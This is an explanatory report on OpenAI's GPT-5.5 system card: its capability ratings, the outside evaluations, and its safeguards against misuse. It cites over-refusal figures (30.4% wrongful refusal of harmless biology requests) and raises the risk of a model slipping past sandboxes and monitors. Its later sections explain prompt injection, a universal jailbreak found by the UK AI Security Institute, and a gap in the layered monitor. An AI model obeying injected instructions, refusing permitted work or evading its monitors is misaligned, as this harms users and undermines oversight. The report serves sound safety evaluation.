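# OpenAI's GPT-5.5 System Card and Its Safety Conclusions

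## What is the GPT-5.5 system card, and what does it conclude?

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model, what the tests found and which safeguards apply. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* on 23 April 2026, the day it released GPT-5.5. It updated the card on 24 April, when it made the model available through its API, which lets outside developers' software call the model. In the card, OpenAI makes its public case for releasing GPT-5.5, whose abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity it rates at a level that requires safeguards before release under its own policy.

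OpenAI built GPT-5.5 for long jobs that a user can hand over without specifying every detail. *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), the launch post, lists coding, online research, data analysis, documents and spreadsheets, and operating software, with the model planning the work, using tools and checking its own results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of complex command-line work, compared with 75.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. On an internal set of coding tasks that would take a person a median of about 20 hours, it scored 73.1%, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The model's persistence on long tasks also matters for safety, because OpenAI credits it for the model's better results in simulated network attacks.

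### The policy behind the ratings

The card's main ratings come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was current at the time of the release. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Many concerns about chatbots fall well below that threshold, and OpenAI handles those under other policies.

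OpenAI treats a capability as a "Tracked Category", and measures it for every release the framework covers, if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be an identifiable causal path to the harm, a way to measure the capability, and a plausible scenario in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three capabilities that qualify are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

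Each category has two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts the difference plainly: a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open routes without precedent. The framework itself has a more specific test for each category:

- In biology and chemistry, a High model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human once someone connects it to the right equipment.
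- In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation. A Critical model, working without human help, develops working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's makers) at every level of severity across many hardened critical systems. Alternatively, it plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from nothing more than a broadly stated goal.
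- In AI self-improvement, a High model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A Critical model can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generational advance, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace holding for several months.

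The requirements for High capability differ by category. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have security controls (chiefly against theft of the model) and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally. In cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against what its users or developers intend, before large-scale use inside the company. In self-improvement, it needs only security controls.

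If a model reaches Critical capability, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it wrote the framework, and it committed to halting further development until it had. A commentator on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the response to Critical capabilities as something the company had not yet figured out. OpenAI can release GPT-5.5 with safeguards at the High level in cybersecurity, but at the Critical level it would have had to stop work on the model until it had written a standard for safeguards.

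The decision goes through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. Staff first run automated tests with thresholds fixed in advance and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper study first, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model or its safeguards fail) or outside evaluation. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows, and the group judges whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It weighs the model's capability, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose.

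The group can only make recommendations. The final decision belongs to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI reports that this internal group found GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards sufficient, based on an internal version of the card that outside readers do not have.

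### What OpenAI concluded

| Area | Conclusion for GPT-5.5 | What OpenAI did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High | Applied the safeguards it had described for GPT-5 |
| Cybersecurity | High, below Critical | Expanded its cyber safeguards beyond those for GPT-5.4 |
| AI self-improvement | No plausible chance of reaching High | Nothing further under this category |
| Serious harm by the model inside OpenAI | No current evidence of the misalignment or long-range autonomy this would need | Continued to monitor internal use |

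Neither High rating was new, since OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both domains and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. But GPT-5.5 came closer to the Critical threshold than earlier models, so the card includes new tests designed specifically to rule out that rating.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer has a "medium" rating, although some automated summaries of the card give GPT-5.5 one in one area or another. The first version of the framework had four levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI dropped the bottom two in 2025, saying they had played no operational part in its work. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower levels could be called non-functional, but describes them as useful for comparing how dangerous different models were. With only High and Critical left, "below High" covers both a model that is nowhere near that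 threshold and one that has almost reached it.

OpenAI says GPT-5.5 has no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold for self-improvement, which is a stronger claim than that the model falls below it. The framework uses the same phrase in its rule on scope, which covers a release if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. The card also shortens the threshold's definition to the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer. The framework defines the threshold by the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher an assistant of that ability, which concerns how much faster OpenAI works. The card's tests measure something related but different, whether the model can complete particular engineering and debugging tasks.

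The conclusion about harm inside OpenAI comes at the end of the chapter on cyber safeguards because, under the framework, High capability in cybersecurity triggers the requirement about misalignment. A model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get around the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI uses to control it. OpenAI can meet the requirement in several ways, including by arguing that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks autonomously or that it shows very little sign of deception or scheming. OpenAI uses both arguments for GPT-5.5. But it words the result as an absence of evidence, whereas for the Critical cyber threshold it states outright that the model lacks the capability.

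### What the tests cover

Beyond its four headline conclusions, the card also covers disallowed content, accidental deletion of users' work, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), medical answers, factual errors, bias, and how easily a monitor can read the model's reasoning. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before release. Outside organisations also contributed: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

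Most of this work concerned a single configuration of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also sells GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model running with more parallel computation on each question. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

Where the card has figures for both models, Pro is sometimes clearly stronger. On a multiple-choice test of the hands-on laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.5 fell short of the experts' consensus score of 80% when OpenAI excluded refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%. On a set of biochemistry problems, GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro scored 8.29 points higher, both well below the 30-point increase that OpenAI had decided beforehand would call for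 further investigation. Both models did badly on two design-related tasks. GPT-5.5 identified the protein that binds its target in 0.4% of cases and Pro in none, against a level of concern of 50%. In designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.5 beat a freely available method 13.82% of the time and Pro did so 16.5% of the time, against a threshold of 80%.

In biology and chemistry, these gaps do not affect the rating, because OpenAI already treats the model as High and applies the safeguards. They are more of a concern in cybersecurity. OpenAI ran Pro on one benchmark of web vulnerabilities, and both it and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than earlier models. It skipped Pro on a set of hacking puzzles because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them, and it reports results for simulated network attacks only for GPT-5.5. Yet under its framework, OpenAI intends to test at the "highest-capability tier of system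 settings", to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The strongest reassurance is that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 large amounts of computation in the tests it designed to rule out Critical, which partly makes up for the missing Pro tests.

Unless the card notes otherwise, OpenAI ran its tests on prepared tasks and replayed conversations rather than on the live service. Some tests leave out the live service's automated filters, so OpenAI expects the model to produce disallowed content less often in real use than it did in the tests.

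Tests of dangerous capabilities are expected to err in the other direction, by understating what the model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since better prompting, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out abilities that neither it nor its outside testers saw. A model that performs at a High level in a test has at least that much ability, even if the testing missed some of what it can do. But "below Critical" and "no plausible chance of High" are claims about what a model cannot do, so a lower bound supports them only if the gap between the measured ability and the threshold is larger than the ability the testers missed.

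### Two versions of the card

The card is available as a PDF and as a web page, and the two versions differ. The note on the web page mentions one update, dated 24 April, which added information about safeguards for the API. One safeguard is an identifier that lets OpenAI trace misuse to a single end user of a customer's product, so that it doesn't have to penalise the whole customer. The card also describes arrangements with customers whose users do a lot of security work.

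The note does not mention some other differences. The first version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) opened the section on self-improvement by ruling out High capability for "GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model, where the web page has "GPT-5.5". This was almost certainly text left over from the earlier model's card. Elsewhere the PDF states the conclusion for GPT-5.5 by name, the results under the faulty paragraph include GPT-5.5's, and there is still a footnote on where to get help with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The error does not change the rating, but for a short time the paragraph stating one of the card's central findings was about the wrong model.

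A more substantive change concerns SecureBio's results. In the PDF, OpenAI reported that the versions SecureBio tested had stronger guardrails than the previous leading OpenAI model against giving out actionable and dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses). On the web page, OpenAI drops that comparison and describes the model's tendency to steer such questions towards safer answers as consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. The update note doesn't explain the change. Where the PDF and the web page differ, the web page is the better guide to OpenAI's current position.

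### GPT-5.5 Instant and later models

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate card for GPT-5.5 Instant, its faster model for everyday questions. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the original model "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to distinguish the two. According to the card, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology/chemistry.

OpenAI based Instant's cyber rating on tests at a very high reasoning effort setting, where it roughly matched GPT-5.4 Thinking. Even at that setting, it did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking, especially on long tasks. Users get Instant at a low setting, so testing it at the high one was a stricter approach than using GPT-5.5's results as a proxy for Pro's.

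GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's leading model only briefly. At one point, OpenAI's help pages listed GPT-5.5 models as the default for all ChatGPT users. According to a reply in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.6 Sol then took over the medium and higher reasoning settings on eligible plans, while GPT-5.5 Instant remained the default for quick answers. A later OpenAI help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for everyday questions on the Free and Go plans. The newest list, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, has GPT-6.2 in Instant and Thinking versions and GPT-6 Pro for the hardest work.

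## Why did OpenAI rate GPT-5.5 High but not Critical?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below Critical in cybersecurity mainly because, in its most open-ended test, the model found promising flaws in well-defended software but could not turn them into complete working attacks. A model qualifies as Critical if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits" at every level of severity, unaided, across many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. OpenAI tested directly whether GPT-5.5 could develop zero-day exploits, but its case that the model cannot mount novel attacks is weaker because it rests largely on those same zero-day results.

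### The search for flaws in hardened software

The most important test is VulnLMP, in which OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for unknown flaws in widely used, hardened programs, including browsers. The model had access to the source code and could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel over several days. It had to decide where to look, build its own tools, discard misleading results and try to turn a bug into something an attacker could use. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead, and for stronger evidence it required a reproducible result and proof from a verifier the model did not control.

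GPT-5.5 kept up investigations for days and found credible leads in hardened software. It sometimes gained some control over the program, which is a step towards an exploit. But it never independently produced a full working exploit, or any other Critical-level result that the verifier confirmed. OpenAI attributes this to poor judgement about which leads to pursue further and how to develop them, and says breadth of search was not the main problem. OpenAI counts VulnLMP as evidence both for rating the model High and against rating it Critical.

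This is fairly strong evidence, because the definition is demanding and GPT-5.5 produced no functional exploit of critical severity in any of the projects tested. However, OpenAI does not publish the number of projects or runs, or how much computation it used, and it limits the finding to software in "standard configurations". It also describes the investigations as "supervised and redirected over time" without saying whether people or software redirected them. If people did, the model failed with more help than the definition allows, which would strengthen OpenAI's case.

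OpenAI's easier tests add little on this point, because GPT-5.5 scores close to the maximum on them. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it scored 96% on professional-level hacking puzzles, up from 88%, and 93% on a benchmark of web vulnerabilities, up from 90% (thezvi, *GPT 5.5*, 2026).

### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack from planning to the final objective. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 scenarios, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

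OpenAI gave each model 16 trials at each scenario and counted the scenario as passed if any trial succeeded. A model that succeeds in 10% of trials would fail all 16 about 19% of the time (0.9^16), so it would pass about 81% of the time. At that rate on every scenario, it would pass about 12 of the 15 on average, and a success rate of about 16% would be enough to average 14. GPT-5.5's score therefore shows that it can complete nearly all of these attacks, but it could still fail most attempts. Chance may also explain why GPT-5.3-Codex passed one scenario that the newer GPT-5.4 failed.

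Counting any success makes sense for a safety rating because an attacker can often try again. But on a real network, fifteen failed attempts might alert someone.

Even a perfect score on these scenarios would not put GPT-5.5 at Critical, because OpenAI built them around weaknesses that attackers are likely to meet in practice, while the definition of Critical requires novel strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.5 is not Critical because it had limited success at finding and exploiting novel vulnerabilities in other tests. But an attack can also be novel if it combines known weaknesses in a way defenders did not expect. One scenario that GPT-5.5 passed and GPT-5.4 failed temporarily locks out a model that triggers too many defences, but OpenAI reports no test on a fully hardened network.

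### What outside testers found

Irregular's results support the High rating. Irregular tested GPT-5.5 on individual hacking skills and on CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long scenarios. GPT-5.5 solved every individual challenge at least once, including three that GPT-5.4 had not, though its average success rate ranged from 98% in simulated network attacks to 54% in evading detection. It solved 7 of the 11 long scenarios, up from 5 for GPT-5.4, and its average success rate was 26%, up from 9%. If that average weights the 11 scenarios equally, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 41% of the time on the seven it solved, roughly double GPT-5.4's rate on its five. The average cost per success on these scenarios also fell by a factor of 2.7.

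Irregular concluded that the model may remove some bottlenecks to scaling attacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, which is close to the framework's definition of High. But it saw limits in areas such as operational security, an attacker's ability to avoid exposure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) cautions readers to treat the results as a measure of "assisted reasoning" rather than of performance in real attacks.

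The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a smaller change. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's hacking puzzles and on a benchmark of vulnerability discovery, but CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly. OpenAI gives no figures for these tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the most detailed outside evidence, and its figures changed over the following weeks. Its main cyber range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. A week later, AISI published its own results, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports as 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 3 of 10.

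| AISI test | OpenAI's card, 23 April | AISI's post, 30 April | AISI, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 32-step range | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 32-step range | Not named; best result by any model was 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10, newer version |
| GPT-5.5, expert-level single tasks | 66.7% | 71.4% | Not given |

AISI attributes the improvement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to a newer checkpoint (a version of a model saved during or after training). It doesn't explain the change for GPT-5.5. AISI may have tested a different checkpoint or run the same one again. A larger budget of tokens (the small units of text a model processes) is less likely to explain the change, because OpenAI's card and AISI's May post both give a limit of 100 million.

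Ten attempts are too few to show a real difference between these results. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed one, two or three times in about 77% of ten-attempt tests. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten attempts, and about 7% to 65% for three. The results show that GPT-5.5 can complete the range, which neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex did, but not how often it can do so or whether it improved between April and May.

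AISI judged that GPT-5.5 may be able to attack at least small, poorly secured company networks on its own once someone has gained access. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) notes that AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. GPT-5.5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that came before the control system, so this failure is limited evidence of how well it can attack such systems.

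### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

In AISI's April results, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. On the 32-step range, Mythos Preview had one more success in ten attempts than GPT-5.5.

By May, Mythos Preview had pulled ahead. Its newer checkpoint completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

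Mowshowitz calls Mythos "Critical in Cybersecurity" and GPT-5.5 only High. He argues that GPT-5.5 is very good at isolated tasks but cannot plan and combine them as Mythos can. The rating for Mythos is his own, since OpenAI's framework applies only to OpenAI's models. AISI's April results alone gave little reason to put the two models in different categories, but its May results fit his view better.

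### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.4 as High in biology, and the new results gave it no reason to lower the rating. The High rating concerns whether a model can help novices, so the most relevant tests measure practical laboratory knowledge. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves and introduced errors for the model to diagnose. Mowshowitz puts GPT-5.5's score at 50%, up from 36% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's threshold was 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs.

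Other results were closer to the experts' level or below it. Every model scored below the experts' 54% on questions about published lab procedures. On the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, GPT-5.5 Pro was the only model to outscore the experts, by a small margin.

In biology, the concern shifts from known threats at High to new ones at Critical. OpenAI does not separately argue in the card that GPT-5.5 falls short of Critical in this area. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's design tests, including the protein-binding test on which GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

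That 0.4% is hard to interpret. The model is given five similar proteins, only one of which binds to the target, and isn't told how many do. If a correct answer means naming exactly the right combination, random guessing among the 32 possibilities would succeed at least once in four attempts about 12% of the time. GPT-5.5 did far worse, which suggests that it repeated the same mistake. OpenAI had deliberately chosen candidates that all looked promising to standard prediction software, and the model may have accepted several of them each time. GPT-5.5 still failed, but the drop from GPT-5.4's 3.46% doesn't necessarily mean that it has less knowledge of biology.

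CAISI tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in capability over a version of GPT-5 trained without refusals. This is somewhat reassuring about expert misuse, though OpenAI again gives no scores.

SecureBio found more cause for concern. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on SecureBio's test of practical virology, the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested, and was the first OpenAI model to outperform every expert who took the test. It also did better than the experts on SecureBio's other three knowledge tests, although many of the experts answered only some of the questions. It was strong on tasks that required software tools but did not surpass other leading models, and its frequent refusals made one set of results hard to interpret.

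Some of those refusals still contained useful information, because GPT-5.5 would decline a request, suggest a safer alternative and then answer part of the original question. Three of SecureBio's scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release checkpoints. They found that the models tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical details, which probably limits how much they help a novice but could still be useful to an expert. SecureBio called the potential for helping experts plan "a critical biosecurity consideration", but it wasn't using "critical" as a rating under OpenAI's framework.

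The PDF version of the card claimed stronger guardrails, but OpenAI's web page replaced that claim with a passage that matches the summary in SecureBio's report word for word. The revision therefore corrected a claim that was more favourable than SecureBio's conclusion. Both versions leave out a sentence from the same summary, in which SecureBio warned that changing how a prompt was constructed could weaken the refusals.

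SecureBio tested checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model and, according to the card, planned to repeat its tests on the released version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) may include a result from that repeat. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on a test of rare biological knowledge, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, compared with 53.2% for the April checkpoint. SecureBio does not say whether the higher figure comes from the planned repeat or from a different test set-up.

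### AI self-improvement

OpenAI used four tests of engineering and research skills to argue that GPT-5.5 is well short of the High threshold, whose standard is a strong mid-career research engineer.

The largest gain was on MLE-Bench, where the model enters 30 machine-learning competitions and succeeds if it earns at least a bronze medal. Mowshowitz gives GPT-5.5's score as 37%, up from 23%. GPT-5.5 improved only slightly on a test of making changes to OpenAI's internal code.

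The other two tests use problems from OpenAI's own research. In one, the model has to debug 41 real experiments whose faults took experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and complete six tasks that involve finding misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4, and it was less reliable on problems that would take a person longer. The other, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, has 20 problems that each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. GPT-5.5 scored 1.7% and the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8%, a difference of less than one problem.

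GPT-5.5's near-zero score on OpenAI-Proof does not show that it is worse than a mid-career engineer, because an engineer working alone might also fail at a problem that held up a whole team for a day. The debugging test is a fairer comparison, and GPT-5.5 scored about 50% on it.

Mowshowitz calls the High threshold "ludicrously high" but agrees that GPT-5.5 does not meet it, and he thinks the model would probably not meet a fairer one either. His objection therefore matters more for later models, which could speed up AI research considerably while remaining below High.

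He also objects that OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 Pro with GPT-5.4 Thinking and leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of Pro's lead on the biochemistry test, for example, comes from the new model and how much from the extra computation. The omission does not affect comparisons with a fixed threshold or an expert's score, though.

### Can these tests rule out Critical?

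OpenAI's test results are only a lower bound on GPT-5.5's capabilities, so the model might pass a test it failed if given more computation or better tools. This matters in practice because AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on single tasks and 100 million on cyber ranges, and performance was still improving at those limits. AISI later added that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits.

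Further training can also improve results. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded on the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and AISI notes that large capability gains do not always require a new model release.

OpenAI's best answer is that it tried hard to get more out of the model. It ran VulnLMP with a lot of computation, and AISI and CAISI each had access to a version with reduced refusals, so their results do not depend only on the release version, which refuses more requests. If OpenAI is right that the model's main weakness was judgement, more searching alone would probably help less than AISI's rising scores suggest. An expert could supply the missing judgement, but the model would then not be working without human intervention. An expert working with the model would still be dangerous, and that is one of the risks the High safeguards are meant to address.

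GPT-5.5 does too well on most of the other cyber tests for them to reveal much about whether it falls short of Critical. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it solved five of AISI's six longest single tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The case against Critical therefore depends heavily on VulnLMP. The VulnLMP results suggest that GPT-5.5 is unlikely to produce zero-day exploits autonomously across many hardened systems, but they leave more doubt about novel attacks on well-defended networks, which nobody tested directly.

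OpenAI gave its next flagship family the same ratings. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published by OpenAI on 9 July, rates all three models High in cybersecurity and biology and below High in self-improvement. On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*). Astra is a different model, so its rating does not show that OpenAI underrated GPT-5.5. But the rating came just over four months after GPT-5.5's release, so OpenAI had little time to prepare for a capability level whose safeguards it had not specified when it wrote the framework.

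## How well did the safeguards against misuse hold up?

OpenAI reports that its safeguards blocked the serious attacks its outside testers had found, but no independent group has publicly confirmed that they would stop new ones. Before release, experts at the UK's AISI needed six hours to find a method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

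### How the layers work

As a first barrier, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive actions, such as deploying malware, stealing credentials or copying data out of someone else's network. It also trained the model to refuse harmless requests less often and to add fewer warnings.

If the model does answer, an automated monitor can still block the response. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity and, if it does, passes it to a reasoning model. That model matches the response to a category in OpenAI's list of cyber threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to run the reasoning model on every conversation, but anything the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model.

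OpenAI also looks for patterns of misuse across an account. When an account passes a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand. It can then add monitoring, tighten blocking, restrict access to the most advanced cyber capabilities or ban the account. OpenAI says API customers "can include" a safety identifier, which traces misuse to one end user, but it helps only if they do. For some customers that handle a lot of security work, OpenAI keeps content its classifiers flag as a severe risk so that its staff can investigate. It shares threat intelligence with others.

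Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for identity-verified defenders, relaxes some of these restrictions. The programme matters more for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI began blocking two kinds of work for everyone outside it: using AI agents to search for vulnerabilities at scale, and chaining flaws together into exploits. OpenAI thought the model could help attackers most in these areas.

Defenders need the same abilities, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and needs fixing. OpenAI's Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside advisers, wanted ordinary users to be able to keep doing much of this research, as long as they worked on their own systems, open-source code or lab environments and produced only defensive results such as tested patches. The advisers thought some advanced work was too sensitive for general release but still important for emergency response teams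 and specialist defenders.

The programme depends on OpenAI knowing who is using an account. A verified member could misuse their access, or an attacker could take over their account. By July, OpenAI required individual members to turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models.

### How often the model fails on its own

Several of GPT-5.5's scores were worse than its predecessor's. These tests measure only the model's behaviour, without the monitor and account enforcement that also apply in real use.

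| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber prompts from real use | 0.964 | 0.928 | 3.6% to 7.2% |
| Synthetic cyber prompts | 0.973 | 0.975 | 2.7% to 2.5% |
| Prompt injection | 0.998 | 0.963 | 0.2% to 3.7% |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0% to 7.5% |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 5.7% to 13.2% |
| Harassment | 0.790 | 0.822 | 21.0% to 17.8% |

The cyber result is the most relevant to OpenAI's High rating. The failure rate doubled on difficult prompts drawn from real use but barely changed on synthetic prompts, which OpenAI wrote to cover rarer situations. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is that the training to reduce unnecessary refusals made the model more willing to answer borderline requests.

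Biology figures that OpenAI published in July show a trade-off between wrongful refusals and unsafe answers. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.4 Thinking wrongly refused 30.4% of harmless biology requests, while GPT-5.5 refused only 8.3%. But the rate of unsafe answers to dual-use requests rose from 4.5% to 7.4%. For the most severe requests, it hardly changed, from 3.9% to 4.2%. OpenAI gives no such breakdown for cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity test includes both legitimate and prohibited requests, so the 7.2% failure rate may include wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers.

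The weakness was probably fixable. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.981 on the prompts from real use, a failure rate of 1.9%.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read through a tool, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI tested known prompt injections on connectors, which link the model to outside services. GPT-5.5 failed about once in 27 attempts, compared with once in 500 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. That is still far better than GPT-5.1, which failed about a third of the time, but the decline since GPT-5.4 Thinking is a concern in a model built to work through tools. Banning accounts also helps less against these attacks, because the account belongs to the user under attack.

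GPT-5.5's drop on extremism is probably less serious than it looks, because the test may have had only 53 prompts. The scores for GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models all correspond to whole numbers of failures out of 53. On a test of that size, GPT-5.5 would have failed four prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking none, and two equally good models would differ by that much about 12% of the time by chance.

OpenAI attributes the low score on hate to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. GPT-5.5 later scored 1.000 on a test that combined hate and harassment, which fits this explanation, although OpenAI had changed the test by then. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking on disallowed content and says most of the declines are not statistically significant, but it doesn't name the exceptions. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, agrees that the two models are on par. In conversations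 about self-harm with a simulated adversarial user who responds to what the model writes, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.977 to 0.937.

OpenAI built the disallowed-content test from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and it also chose difficult cyber prompts, so none of these failure rates describe ordinary use. To estimate ordinary rates, it took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had GPT-5.5 write the last reply. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the harassment policy, compared with 17.8% on the hard prompts. OpenAI called this method experimental, and in July it said it could not fairly check the April estimates against real use because it had since changed the method.

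The GPT-5.5 card doesn't report what share of harmful content the monitor catches, so its contribution is harder to judge. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, whose monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber examples and 94.8% of biological ones in a deliberately difficult test. OpenAI says the reasoning part of that system performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 model failed on 7.2% of the hard cyber prompts. If the monitor missed 19.4% of those failures, about 1.4% of the prompts would get through both layers. This estimate is rough because the two tests use different examples. It also assumes that the layers fail independently, but attackers will look for prompts that defeat both.

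### AISI's universal jailbreak

AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets a model to answer a whole class of prohibited requests. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts over many turns.

A universal jailbreak weakens one of OpenAI's main reasons for expecting safeguards to work. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and that if an attacker needs a new trick for each turn, the effort grows quickly and the model's work gets worse. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it on every turn, or pass it on to people who couldn't have found it themselves.

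OpenAI made several updates after AISI reported the problem. The version it then gave AISI had a configuration issue, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI does not say in the card whether AISI's original jailbreak still succeeds against the version it launched.

OpenAI instead points to separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the safeguards, including over longer tasks. It reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. But OpenAI had used the campaigns to improve the safeguards, so this result shows at most that the repairs worked against those attacks. A better test would measure how long new attackers took to break the repaired system. AISI could have run that test if it had received a working version.

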